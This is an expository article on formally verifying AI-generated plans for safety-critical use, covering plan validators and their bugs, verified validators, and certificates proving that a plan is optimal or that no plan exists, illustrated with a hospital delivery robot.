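# Formal verification of AI-generated plans in safety-critical use

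## Plans, models and the claims that can be proved

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner takes a description of the present situation, the available actions and a goal, and looks for a course of action that leads from that situation to the goal. Researchers have worked on planning since the 1960s, and planners are now used in manufacturing, healthcare, aerospace and other fields. For most of that time, their users were specialists with specialist tools. Language models have since made planning available to everyday users (Porfirio, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

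Formal verification means establishing, by mathematical proof or exhaustive check, that a plan or program meets a specification, a formal statement of what it must achieve or avoid. This is attractive for safety-critical use because a nurse or flight controller may be unable to judge a plan of two hundred steps by reading it, and a proof does not depend on anyone's impression that the plan looks sensible. But a proof establishes one exact statement about one exact model, and people use "verified" for several statements that differ considerably in strength and in the effort needed to prove them.

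### The planning task

The most studied setting is classical planning, in which every action has exactly one outcome and the planner has full information about the current state. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning task in this setting as a finite set of state variables that are true or false, a finite set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of variables that are true in it. Each action *a* has a cost and three sets of variables: its preconditions pre(*a*), the variables add(*a*) that it makes true and the variables del(*a*) that it makes false. The action is applicable in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and applying it produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), with all other variables unchanged.

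A plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the initial state to the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. Temporal planning adds a start time and a duration to each action, so actions can overlap.

For example, a hospital robot might have to take medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. It can go through an isolation room or use the lift, which takes longer. This task is small enough to write out in full as a table.

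| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | robot in pharmacy, medicine in pharmacy | robot carries medicine | medicine in pharmacy | 1 |
| Pharmacy to isolation room | robot in pharmacy | robot in isolation room | robot in pharmacy | 1 |
| Isolation room to ward | robot in isolation room | robot on ward | robot in isolation room | 1 |
| Pharmacy to lift | robot in pharmacy | robot in lift | robot in pharmacy | 2 |
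| Lift to ward | robot in lift | robot on ward | robot in lift | 1 |
| Hand over | robot on ward, robot carries medicine | medicine delivered | robot carries medicine | 1 |

At the start, the robot and the medicine are both in the pharmacy, and the goal is "medicine delivered". The moves are one-way, so the robot cannot return to the pharmacy after leaving it. Only two sequences reach the goal. In both, the robot picks up the medicine, takes it to the ward and hands it over. The route through the isolation room has a cost of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the route by lift has a cost of 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5.

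Planners usually read such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits the description into two files. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) illustrates the split with a delivery company. The domain file records that trucks can be in cities and carry packages, and that a "drive" action moves a truck from one city to a connected one. The task file specifies a truck in Paris, the package it carries and the goal of having that package in London. The same domain file can be used for any number of tasks, large or small. Before searching, a planner normally fills in the general actions with specific objects (a step called grounding), which produces concrete actions like those in the table.

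Someone has to write the domain model, the formal description of which actions exist, when they apply and what they change. The table has no row for a lift that breaks down and does not record why a hospital has an isolation room.

When an action can have more than one outcome, a fixed sequence is often of little use. Planners then work with a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They output a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A policy for the robot could include an action for when the lift does not come. Claims about policies usually concern probabilities, such as the probability that the robot eventually reaches the ward.

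### Search and text generation

A search-based planner works directly on the formal task. Starting from the initial state, it repeatedly computes the states that the applicable actions produce until it reaches a goal state. This method ensures that the plan works, unless the code has bugs. The seven variables in the robot's task allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, of which the robot can reach only nine, so a program can easily search them all. Each further variable doubles the number of combinations, so planners for realistic tasks rely on a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost that steers the search towards promising states. The standard search algorithm A* returns a lowest-cost plan if its heuristic never overestimates.

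A language model receives the same two files, or a request in plain English, and generates text that reads as a plan. It may reason through the steps, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that each action will be applicable when the plan reaches it. Recent models produce valid plans far more often than early ones did. Corrêa and colleagues gave 360 newly created tasks from eight competition domains to several language models and to leading classical planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best classical planner tested solved 234, and the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152. The classical planners were unaffected because they do not use the meanings of names.

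Language models can now produce valid plans for many tasks, but their plans still need checking because an invalid plan can look just like a valid one. For 115 of the 360 tasks, the best model returned nothing that passed checking. When a search-based planner fails, by contrast, it has typically run out of time or memory and returns no plan. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies of language models that choose and carry out actions, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for such models' plans at the level of the whole task.

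### What "verified" can mean

Anyone who proposes to make verification a condition of deployment has to say which claim should be verified. There are five main candidates.

The weakest claim is that a single plan is valid, meaning that each action is applicable in the state the earlier ones produce and the last state satisfies the goal. A program called a plan validator checks this by executing the plan on the model. In the isolation-room plan, the robot and the medicine are both in the pharmacy, as picking up requires. The robot then carries the medicine into the isolation room and on to the ward, where both preconditions of handing over hold. After the handover, the medicine counts as delivered. The check takes four steps, one for each action.

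A second claim is that the plan obeys a safety rule. Suppose the hospital forbids the robot to carry medicine through the isolation room. This rule applies to every state the plan passes through, including those the goal does not mention. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for rules about order and time, it is written G ¬(robot in isolation room ∧ robot carries medicine), where G stands for "at every step" and ¬ for "not". Dantas and colleagues define a plan as satisfying a safety property if the finite run of states and actions it produces satisfies the formula. The robot's rule is particularly simple because it only requires that a formula with no reference to time be false throughout the plan. Steinmetz and colleagues (2022) call such a formula an avoid condition in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*.

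Validity and safety are independent. The isolation-room plan delivers the medicine but breaks the rule in the state after its second action. The empty plan, in which the robot stays where it is, obeys the rule but delivers nothing. This is why the safe success rate, the measure Dantas and colleagues use, counts a task only if the agent both completed it correctly and kept to the rule.

Optimality is a much larger claim than validity because it covers every valid plan π′, including those nobody has written down: cost(π) ≤ cost(π′). One can compare two valid plans directly, but a realistic task may have an astronomical number of them, or infinitely many if the robot can go round in circles. A plan is its own evidence of validity, but it contains no evidence that a lower-cost valid plan does not exist. Planning researchers routinely check validity, whereas Dold and colleagues describe the certification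 of optimality as still in its infancy. Their approach relies on the fact that a plan of cost *B* is optimal if it is valid and the task has no solution that costs less than *B*.

The claim that no plan exists also covers every possible sequence. If the lift is out of service and the rule is in force, the robot has no permitted way to the ward, and "no plan" is the right and useful answer, since a person can then carry the medicine. A wrong "no plan" answer gives the user nothing to inspect, and the staff might even conclude that they have to suspend the rule. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023) found such errors in Madagascar, an established planner that translates the question "is there a plan of at most *h* steps?" into a formula of propositional logic. In at least 24 cases, the formula had no solution although a plan within the limit existed.

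Evidence for unsolvability or optimality can also be very long. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, point out that for most relevant kinds of planning it can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the size of the task. This holds unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which few computer scientists expect. Careful design keeps the evidence short for many tasks, but not all.

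Finally, one may claim that the planner always answers correctly. This is a claim about a program, and it covers every task in some class, including those that nobody has posed yet. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) studies programs that take any state and goal of a domain and return a plan. It defines a correct plan in Lean, an interactive theorem prover in which people or programs write proofs that a small kernel checks. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had a language model write heuristics for thirteen domains, together with Lean proofs that these never overestimate. Each proof holds for all tasks of its domain that meet stated assumptions, and some of the test tasks had 57 times as many objects as the largest example available to the model. The system refused three of the 1,170 test tasks because they did not meet the assumptions. In both projects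 a language model contributes to planning, but nobody has to trust its text because the proofs establish properties of a program.

### A safe-looking proof and a missing rule

All five claims hold relative to a model. Pereira and colleagues state that their system's guarantees apply to the PDDL description, and that plans made from an inaccurate description can still be unsafe or inefficient in reality.

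In the robot example, omitting one rule changes which plan is optimal, even though every row of the action table is accurate. Without the rule about the isolation room, the plan of cost 4 is valid and optimal, and any proof of its optimality is correct. With the rule, the lowest-cost permitted plan is the lift plan, which has cost 5. Whether the lift plan is optimal therefore depends on the description, although neither the plan nor the building has changed.

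Optimisation makes the omission worse. A planner that accepts any valid plan might choose the lift, but one that accepts only a minimum-cost plan will always go through the isolation room. More generally, a rule can only remove plans from consideration, so it can never lower the minimum cost. Whenever the rule raises that cost (here by 1), an optimal planner without the rule will break it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes the general difficulty in terms of objectives. Designers formalise "perform task X" when they should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen et al., 2022) takes from that paper the example of a robot that breaks a vase because the vase stands on the shortest path.

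The hospital can supply the missing rule in three ways, and the choice affects what a later check can detect. It can keep the rule as a separate specification, so that the cost-4 plan remains valid but fails the safety check. It can instead add "robot does not carry medicine" to the domain model's preconditions for entering the isolation room, so that the plan is no longer executable and an ordinary validator rejects it. Or it can raise the cost of entering with medicine from 1 to, for example, 10. The route through the isolation room then costs 13, and an optimal planner sends the robot by the lift. But the isolation-room route is still allowed, so if the lift were out of service, the planner would return the cost-13 plan as the best available, whereas either of the first two methods would leave no permitted plan.

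The description of a particular case can also contain errors. When Pereira and colleagues ran their assumption checks on published competition tasks, they found one whose initial state listed a tile as clear while a robot stood on it. A plan that moved a second robot onto the occupied tile could have been valid. The organisers have since corrected the file. Planning specialists wrote the benchmark and still made this mistake, which suggests that a hospital should not expect care alone to prevent similar ones.

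### Three ways to earn trust

Even if the model is right, we still need a reason to believe a planner's output, and Abdulaziz and Kurz distinguish three such reasons.

One way to gain trust in a planner is good engineering: clean code, reviews and testing. This takes comparatively little effort but is necessarily incomplete, because tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, notes another difficulty with testing software, which also applies to planners. A good test needs an input with a known correct answer, and if correct answers were easy to find, there would be less need for the program.

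In certified computation, a program outputs each answer with a certificate, or witness, which *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) describes as an easily verified proof that no bug has compromised that particular answer. An independent and much simpler program, the checker, examines the certificate. The planner can therefore be arbitrarily complex, or be a language model, because the checker will reject a wrong answer. However, the checker cannot make the planner produce an answer, and because certificates for some claims can be exponentially long, checking may take about as much work as planning.

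The most demanding option is to prove the program itself correct, so that the guarantee holds for all its inputs. Abdulaziz and Kurz used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to do this for a program that, like Madagascar, turns planning tasks into logical formulas. Their program exposed Madagascar's errors. They regard such a proof as giving the highest possible trust, but it takes intensive effort. Verified programs are also usually slower than ordinary software, because proving every performance optimisation correct is rarely feasible. Theirs was about ten times slower than Madagascar.

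A checker is sound if everything it accepts is true, and complete if everything true has a proof that it accepts. Neither property is worth much alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Abdulaziz and Kurz proved both properties for their translation. Any plan read back from a solution of the formula is valid, and if a plan within the step limit exists, the formula has a solution. A language model that writes plans has neither property. Corrêa and colleagues ran every generated plan through the validator VAL and discarded the failures. This filter stops invalid plans, but the model can still fail to find a plan when one exists.

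A machine-checked proof still depends on a trusted base, meaning the software, definitions and translations that must be right for the result to hold but that nobody has proved correct. For LeanPlan, Pereira and colleagues list Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, the parser that reads the PDDL files, and the Lean definitions of what PDDL means. Wang and Abdulaziz rely on an unverified program for grounding. Abdulaziz and Kurz have no proof that their parser reads its input correctly, though they kept it short enough for a person to inspect. Anyone who checks plans with an ordinary validator must trust that validator too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) report in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* that VAL, one such validator, accepted faulty plans as correct.

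## Checking that a plan works

Of the five claims, validity is the easiest to check, because a validator needs only the planning task and the plan. The validator tracks the current state and the total cost, starting with the initial state and a cost of zero. For each action in order, it tests whether the preconditions hold in the current state. If any precondition fails, it rejects the plan. Otherwise, it applies the action's effects and adds the action's cost to the total. After the last action, it tests whether the goal holds.

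The robot's plan by lift passes every test:

| Action | State afterwards | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | robot in pharmacy, medicine in pharmacy | 0 |
| Pick up | robot in pharmacy, robot carries medicine | 1 |
| Pharmacy to lift | robot in lift, robot carries medicine | 3 |
| Lift to ward | robot on ward, robot carries medicine | 4 |
| Hand over | robot on ward, medicine delivered | 5 |

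Suppose the planner leaves out "Pick up". Both moves still work, because their preconditions concern only the robot's position. The handover then fails because the robot carries nothing. The validator rejects the plan at its last action, although the mistake is at the beginning. If the planner leaves out "Hand over" instead, every remaining action is applicable and only the goal test fails.

A bare rejection is of little help to someone repairing a long plan. VAL, the validator that most planning competitions use, can also give advice. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes how the validator finds the unsatisfied parts of a failed precondition and lists what would have to change. For the robot, the advice would be to make "robot carries medicine" true before the handover. Only "Pick up" does that, and it requires the robot to be in the pharmacy, so inserting it just before the handover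 would fail too. In general, VAL's advice identifies the missing condition but not the action that should supply it. *PyVAL*, a newer validator written in Python, produces similar messages for both language models and people.

### Why checking is cheaper than planning

The work of validating a plan grows with its length and the size of each action's preconditions and effects. Validating a plan of twenty actions takes twenty rounds of the loop. If ten actions are applicable at each step, a planner has 10²⁰ possible sequences of that length to choose from. Heuristics let it ignore most of them, but every known planning method takes exponential time in the worst case.

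Validation is fast only relative to the length of the plan, and some plans are very long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of 20 discs takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a validator has to execute them all. Most plans that people want to carry out are far shorter.

### Plans with overlapping actions

The hospital robot does one thing at a time. When actions overlap, one may depend on something that another changes while the first is still under way, so testing preconditions only at the start of each action is not enough. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) defines validity for such plans by splitting every action into a start snap action, an end snap action and an invariant. The snap actions are instantaneous, and each has its own preconditions and effects. The invariant is a condition on the state that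 must hold between them.

Their example has two elevators and two passengers who want to swap floors. Passenger 0 is on floor 1 with elevator 1, whose door is closed. Passenger 1 is on floor 0 with elevator 0, whose door is open. To start entering an elevator, a passenger must be on the same floor as the elevator, and the door must stay open until the passenger is inside. Abdulaziz and Koller give a valid plan of eleven actions, which begins like this:

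| Time | What starts or ends | What must hold just before | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | elevator 1's door starts to open | elevator 1's door is closed | nothing |
| 0.75 | passenger 1 starts to enter elevator 0 | passenger 1 and elevator 0 are on floor 0 | passenger 1 leaves floor 0 |
| 1 | elevator 1's door finishes opening | elevator 0's door is open | elevator 1's door is open |
| 1.25 | passenger 1 finishes entering elevator 0; passenger 0 starts to enter elevator 1 | elevator 0's door is open; passenger 0 and elevator 1 are on floor 1 | passenger 1 is in elevator 0; passenger 0 leaves floor 1 |
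| 1.5 | elevator 0's door starts to close | both doors are open | nothing |

At times 1 and 1.25, the condition on elevator 0's door is the invariant of passenger 1's entry. In general, let *t*ᵢ be the times at which any action starts or ends, in order, and let *M*ᵢ be the state just before *t*ᵢ. The plan is valid if its last state satisfies the goal and four conditions hold at every *t*ᵢ:

- *M*ᵢ satisfies the invariants of all actions under way just before *t*ᵢ.
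- *M*ᵢ satisfies the preconditions of all snap actions at *t*ᵢ.
- No two snap actions at *t*ᵢ interfere with each other.
- The next state is *M*ᵢ without everything these snap actions make false, plus everything they make true.

Two snap actions interfere if one changes a variable that the other's precondition mentions, or if one makes true what the other makes false. Interfering actions cannot happen at the same instant, because the result could depend on which one a computer processed first. In the elevator example, the plan must leave a gap, however short, between the moment a door finishes closing and the moment it starts to reopen, because opening requires a closed door.

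An entry that starts at *t*′ and lasts for *d* requires the door to stay open right up to its end, so the Isabelle definition tests the invariant at every time point *t* with *t*′ < *t* ≤ *t*′ + *d*. The formula in the body of the paper has *t* < *t*′ + *d* instead. Under that version, elevator 0's door could finish closing at time 1, in the middle of passenger 1's entry, and no later test would detect this. The error does not affect the validator, whose proof uses the Isabelle definition, but a programmer working from the printed formula would have copied it.

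Even the correct definition accepts a plan in which a passenger walks in while the door is closing, because in this model the door counts as open until the closing action ends.

Abdulaziz and Koller make the definition executable by turning each invariant into an extra action with preconditions but no effects. They place it midway between neighbouring time points, for example at 0.875, between 0.75 and 1. This makes the temporal plan a sequence of instantaneous steps, so the validator can run the same loop as for the robot, with an added test for interference.

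VAL works similarly but requires interfering actions to be at least ε apart, where ε is a fixed time set by the user. If ε is too large, VAL rejects plans that are otherwise valid. Abdulaziz and Koller calculate with exact fractions and accept any gap greater than zero. This simplifies the definition, but a real door needs some minimum time between two commands, so the modeller has to write that time into the actions.

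VAL can also check quantities that change continuously. Howey and colleagues used it on operations plans for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery had to stay above a minimum charge while solar power replenished it and the lander's activities drained it. Testing such a condition only at the start and end of an interval can miss a violation. One of their examples is *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 > 0 for *t* between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at *t* = 0 and 73 at *t* = 3, but it is −1 at *t* = 1. The validator therefore has to find where the expression crosses zero, and VAL restricts the equations it accepts to keep this feasible.

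Without restrictions, validation can become impossible. In *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, Fox and Long (2006) show that events in PDDL+, an extension of PDDL for tasks that mix continuous change with discrete events, can imitate any computer program. The correctness of a plan then depends on whether the program ever stops. No algorithm can decide that for all programs, so no validator can give the right answer for every PDDL+ plan.

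### Errors in the validator

A validator increases trust in a plan mainly because it is simpler than the planner that produced it. VAL, a validator written in C++, is no longer very simple. It covers many versions of PDDL, and Abdulaziz and Lammich argue that its performance optimisations sometimes obscure how the code relates to the definition of a valid plan.

Parts of that definition are open to interpretation, so two validators can disagree about a plan even if neither has a bug. PDDL assigns types to objects, and an action accepts only objects of suitable types. A type can also have the form "either A or B". If a file declares an object as "either robot or trolley" and an action accepts only robots, a validator could accept the object because it may be a robot, or reject it because it may be a trolley. Abdulaziz and Lammich take the stricter view and require every possible type of the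 object to be acceptable. PDDL's grammar also lets a type have an "either" type as its parent. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that validators seem to interpret this differently, and left it out.

Howey and colleagues had hoped that VAL itself would settle such questions. They argue that few people read a formal semantics in full, but anyone can run a plan through a program and see whether it behaves as expected. They add that researchers need a common standard because a proof of a planner's soundness depends on how its authors formulated the semantics. This is a good argument for a shared validator, but a bug in that validator affects everyone who relies on it.

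Abdulaziz and Lammich found several such bugs. VAL treated the facts (P OA OB) and (P O AOB) as the same, although they concern different objects and are identical only once the spaces are removed. If an action required the first fact and only the second was true, VAL still allowed the action. The researchers used this to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan containing an action without preconditions.

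Patrik Haslum wrote *INVAL*, the Independent PDDL plan Validator, to try to avoid such problems. He used Common Lisp and kept the code close to the published semantics, which made it slower. INVAL had a bug too: with its type checker on, it ran forever on domains with circular type dependencies. Wrongly accepted plans are the most dangerous of these errors, since a validator that hangs does not approve any plan.

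A validator that handles only classical planning can be much smaller. *ArriVAL* (Asai, 2021) implements one in 941 lines of Common Lisp, few enough for a person to read in full. But INVAL's history suggests that clear code can still contain errors.

### Validators with a correctness proof

Abdulaziz and Lammich base their own validator on a definition of a valid plan written in Isabelle/HOL. It describes execution with two rules. The empty plan leads from a state *M* to a state *M*′ if and only if the two are equal. A plan that begins with action *a* leads from *M* to *M*′ if and only if *a*'s precondition holds in *M* and the rest of the plan leads from the state that *a* produces to *M*′. Nobody has to run this definition, so it need not be fast and can use mathematical sets, which help keep it short. The complete definition takes 50 lines, compared with 163 in INVAL and 224 in VAL, though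 the three validators do not support exactly the same features.

The next task is to turn this definition into a usable program without changing its meaning. Abdulaziz and Lammich did this by stepwise refinement, in which each step comes with a proof that the new version gives the same answers as the old one. They first replaced abstract descriptions with algorithms. For example, the definition requires that one type be reachable from another in the type hierarchy, and the program checks this with a depth-first search. They also combined testing an action's precondition with applying its effects, so the program fills in the action's objects only once. An Isabelle tool then replaced the mathematical sets with efficient search trees, and another generated code in the programming language Standard ML.

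The final theorem has the form

check_plan(*P*, π) succeeds ⟺ *P* is well-formed and π is a valid plan for *P*.

A theorem shows that the validator is sound and complete for well-formed tasks, but the theorem does not cover the plan's cost. Abdulaziz and Koller proved a corresponding theorem for their temporal validator.

Someone relying on the theorem has to trust that the 50-line definition describes what a valid plan should be, but does not need to read the code for the search trees or the depth-first search. Abdulaziz and Lammich proved several sanity checks on the definition, such as that a well-typed plan never produces a state with undeclared facts or objects of the wrong type. The user must also trust Isabelle's kernel, the code generator, the Standard ML compiler, the parser that reads the PDDL files and the command-line program that displays the result. If the parser misread a precondition,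 the validator would correctly check the plan, but against the wrong task. The proofs are public in Abdulaziz and Lammich (2020), *AI Planning Languages Semantics*, so anyone with Isabelle can recheck them.

Verification can make software much slower. Abdulaziz and Lammich mention a verified model checker that is about 400 times slower than its unverified counterpart. To test their validator, they used the planner Fast Downward to generate plans for 27 domains from past planning competitions and ran all three validators on those plans.

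| | VAL | INVAL | Verified validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans accepted | 1,263 | 1,374 | 1,373 |
| Longest run time in the "visitall" domain | 0.53 s | 50.99 s | 1.30 s |

VAL accepted fewer plans than the verified validator and INVAL because it crashed on 111 of them. The other two differed on only one plan, whose task has an empty list of objects. The official grammar forbids an empty list, but VAL and INVAL allow it. The "visitall" domain allows a fair comparison of speed because VAL crashed on none of its 70 plans. In that domain, the verified validator's longest run took about two and a half times as long as VAL's, and INVAL's took almost forty times as long as the verified validator's.

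Abdulaziz and Koller tested their validator for temporal plans on eleven competition domains, using plans from two planners. It agreed with VAL on every plan. It was always slower than VAL, but never took more than a second.

This agreement is weaker evidence for VAL than it may seem, because the plans came from working planners and so show little about how a validator treats invalid ones. The competition plans in the classical experiment also failed to reveal that VAL confuses facts, and the researchers needed specially constructed examples to show it.

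Verified validators are fast enough for checking a single plan, since a hospital can wait a second before its robot sets off. The range of features they support matters more when choosing between them and an unverified validator. The verified classical validator covers most competition tasks, and the verified temporal one adds actions with durations, but neither handles continuous change. For example, they cannot check that the robot's battery stays above a minimum charge throughout the trip, whereas VAL, which is unverified, can.

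## Proving that no cheaper plan exists

A validator can confirm that the lift plan costs 5, but not that every other permitted plan costs at least as much. In a task this small, a person can check this by looking at the other route. A realistic task has too many alternatives for anyone to check one by one.

To make the proof workable, we reason about states instead of plans. Vast numbers of action sequences pass through the same state, and what can happen next depends only on that state. Proving that no goal state can be reached for less than 5 would therefore rule out every cheaper plan at once.

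### Why the evidence can be long

Even reasoning about states does not keep the proof short for every task. Wang and Abdulaziz give a limit of exponential growth in the worst case unless NP = PSPACE. This limit follows from what the two classes contain. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence whose length and checking time grow only polynomially with the size of the question. PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

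Deciding whether a classical planning task has no plan is PSPACE-complete, which means that every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it. If every unsolvable task had a short certificate, this problem would be in NP, and so would everything else in PSPACE. The same difficulty applies to proving that a plan is optimal. Adding an action that reaches the goal immediately, but costs more than any plan for the original task would need to, makes any task solvable. Using this action alone is optimal exactly when the original task has no plan, so a short proof of optimality would also be a short proof of unsolvability.

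The robot's task, however, has a very short certificate.

### A lower bound for the robot

Dold and colleagues call their proof that no plan costs less than some bound *B* a lower-bound certificate.

The certificate describes a property φ of pairs (*s*, *c*), where *s* is a state and *c* is the cost so far. It must come with proofs of three lemmas:

- Initial state lemma: φ holds for the initial state at cost 0.
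- Inductivity lemma: if φ holds for (*s*, *c*) and action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, then φ holds for (*s*′, *c* + cost(*a*)).
- Goal lemma: if φ holds for (*s*, *c*) and *s* is a goal state, then *c* ≥ *B*.

Suppose a plan cost less than *B*. By the initial state lemma, φ holds before its first action. By the inductivity lemma, φ still holds after each action, including the last. The plan would then reach a goal state at a cost below *B* with φ still holding, which contradicts the goal lemma. A property that actions preserve in this way is called an invariant.

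To apply this to the robot, we first add the hospital's rule to the preconditions. Dold and colleagues' format only lets a precondition require that variables be true, so we cannot directly write "robot does not carry medicine". But while the robot is in the pharmacy, the medicine is either there or with the robot, so making "medicine in pharmacy" a precondition for entering the isolation room has the same effect.

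The robot can now reach eight states. The table gives the minimum cost of reaching each one except the state after delivery, for which the minimum is 5.

| Robot's position | Medicine still in pharmacy | Robot carries medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 0 | 1 |
| Isolation room | 1 | impossible |
| Lift | 2 | 3 |
| Ward | 2 | 4 |

Let φ hold for (*s*, *c*) if *s* is one of these eight states and *c* is at least its minimum cost. With *B* = 5, the initial state lemma holds because the robot starts in the pharmacy without medicine, a state with a minimum cost of 0. The goal lemma holds because the only goal state among the eight has a minimum cost of 5.

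To prove the inductivity lemma, we need to check every action applicable in any of the eight states. The cost after each action must be at least the minimum for the new state.

| Action | Carrying medicine before? | Cost after the action | Minimum for the new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | no | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Pharmacy to isolation room | no | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Pharmacy to lift | no | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
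| Isolation room to ward | no | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Lift to ward | no | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 |
| Pharmacy to lift | yes | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Lift to ward | yes | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 |
| Hand over | yes | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 |

Every row passes, so no plan costs less than 5 and the lift plan is optimal. The numbers can come from any source and need not be exact. If we replaced the 2 for an empty-handed robot on the ward with 0, all three lemmas would still hold.

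The proof fails if the claim is false. Without the hospital's rule, the robot can carry the medicine into the isolation room at a cost of 2, and that state is missing from the table. If we add it with a minimum of 2, the next move brings the medicine to the ward at a cost of 3, so we have to lower the listed 4 to 3. The handover then produces a goal state at a cost of 4, so we have to lower the 5 as well, and the goal lemma for *B* = 5 fails. No other φ would work, because the three lemmas together imply that no cheaper plan exists, and without the rule, one does.

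### When there is no plan at all

A similar argument can prove that the robot has no permitted plan when the lift is out of service. We drop the costs and look for a set of states that contains the initial state, contains no goal state and has no action leading out of it. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) call this a separating set in the slides for their conference talk on *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Planning*.

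For the robot, one such set can be described in a single sentence. It contains the states in which the robot is in exactly one place and the medicine is either still in the pharmacy or with the robot in the pharmacy. Picking up the medicine keeps the robot within these states, and so does moving without it. A robot carrying the medicine cannot leave the pharmacy, because the rule blocks one exit and the fault blocks the other. The medicine therefore never reaches the ward.

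Eriksson, Röger and Helmert introduced unsolvability certificates for classical planning in 2017 and a proof system for unsolvable tasks in 2018. Dold and colleagues say that the two forms cover very diverse planning algorithms. Wang and Abdulaziz add that these certificates can be short for large classes of tasks.

A lower-bound certificate can also prove that a task is unsolvable if *B* is large enough. The robot's seven variables allow 128 states, so a plan that never repeats a state has at most 127 actions. No action costs more than 2, so such a plan costs at most 254. If a plan repeats a state, we can cut out the loop and the plan remains valid. A certificate for *B* = 255 therefore rules out every plan.

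### Turning the argument into arithmetic

A person can check eight rows, but a realistic certificate needs a program to check it. Dold and colleagues express the task, φ and the three proofs as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities of the form

*a*₁ℓ₁ + *a*₂ℓ₂ + … ≥ *A*.

Each literal ℓ is either a variable *x*, which is 0 or 1, or its negation x̄ = 1 − *x*. The coefficients and *A* are non-negative whole numbers. These constraints can express logic and arithmetic. For example, *x* + *y* ≥ 1 means "*x* or *y*". If the bits *c*₀ to *c*₃ give the cost so far in binary, "the cost is at least 4" becomes *c*₀ + 2*c*₁ + 4*c*₂ + 8*c*₃ ≥ 4.

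A technique called reification introduces a new variable *r* that is 1 exactly when a given constraint holds. For the cost constraint, this takes two inequalities:

4r̄ + *c*₀ + 2*c*₁ + 4*c*₂ + 8*c*₃ ≥ 4

12*r* + c̄₀ + 2c̄₁ + 4c̄₂ + 8c̄₃ ≥ 12

If *r* = 1, the upper inequality requires a cost of at least 4. If *r* = 0, the lower one requires 15 minus the cost to be at least 12, so the cost is at most 3.

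The new variable can appear in further constraints, so a planner can assemble φ step by step, like a circuit from gates. For the state in which the robot is on the ward with the medicine, the gate is

ward + carries + (the negations of the other five state variables) + *r* ≥ 8.

The left side has eight literals, so all of them must be 1. The robot's φ has one such gate for each of the eight states, and a final constraint requires at least one gate to be 1.

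To encode an action, we need a second copy of every variable to describe the situation afterwards. For "Hand over", the robot must be on the ward with the medicine before the action. After it, "medicine delivered" must be true, "robot carries medicine" must be false, the cost must be exactly 1 higher and everything else must be unchanged. The encoding leaves out any step that brings the cost to *B* or more, since such a step cannot belong to a cheaper plan. A certificate for the robot could therefore omit the last row of the inductivity check.

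The proofs use a system called cutting planes, which starts from the fact that every literal is at least 0 and has three rules for deriving new constraints from old ones. The first adds constraints together, optionally after multiplying them by whole numbers. The second divides a constraint by a whole number and rounds up. The third reduces any coefficient larger than the constant on the constraint's right-hand side to that constant. For example, adding *x* + *y* ≥ 1, *y* + *z* ≥ 1 and *x* + *z* ≥ 1 gives 2*x* + 2*y* + 2*z* ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding up gives *x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 2, so at least two of the three variables are 1. The rounding is sound because the variables cannot take fractional values.

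A shortcut called reverse unit propagation combines many of these steps into one. The checker assumes the opposite of the desired constraint and repeatedly fills in every value that the known constraints force, until it finds a contradiction. For the robot's goal lemma, it assumes that "medicine delivered" is 1, that φ holds and that the cost is below 5. Seven of the eight gates require "medicine delivered" to be 0, so those seven are 0. The remaining gate requires a cost of at least 5, so it is 0 too. This contradicts φ, which needs at least one gate to be 1.

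VeriPB, an existing checker for pseudo-Boolean proofs, can check all these steps. However, a dishonest or faulty planner could supply a valid proof about a different task, so Dold and colleagues place a verifier around VeriPB. The verifier receives the original task, the certificate and the plan's cost as determined by a validator. It confirms that the constraints encode the original task, creates the second copy of φ itself and then has VeriPB check the three proofs.

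### How A* writes the proof

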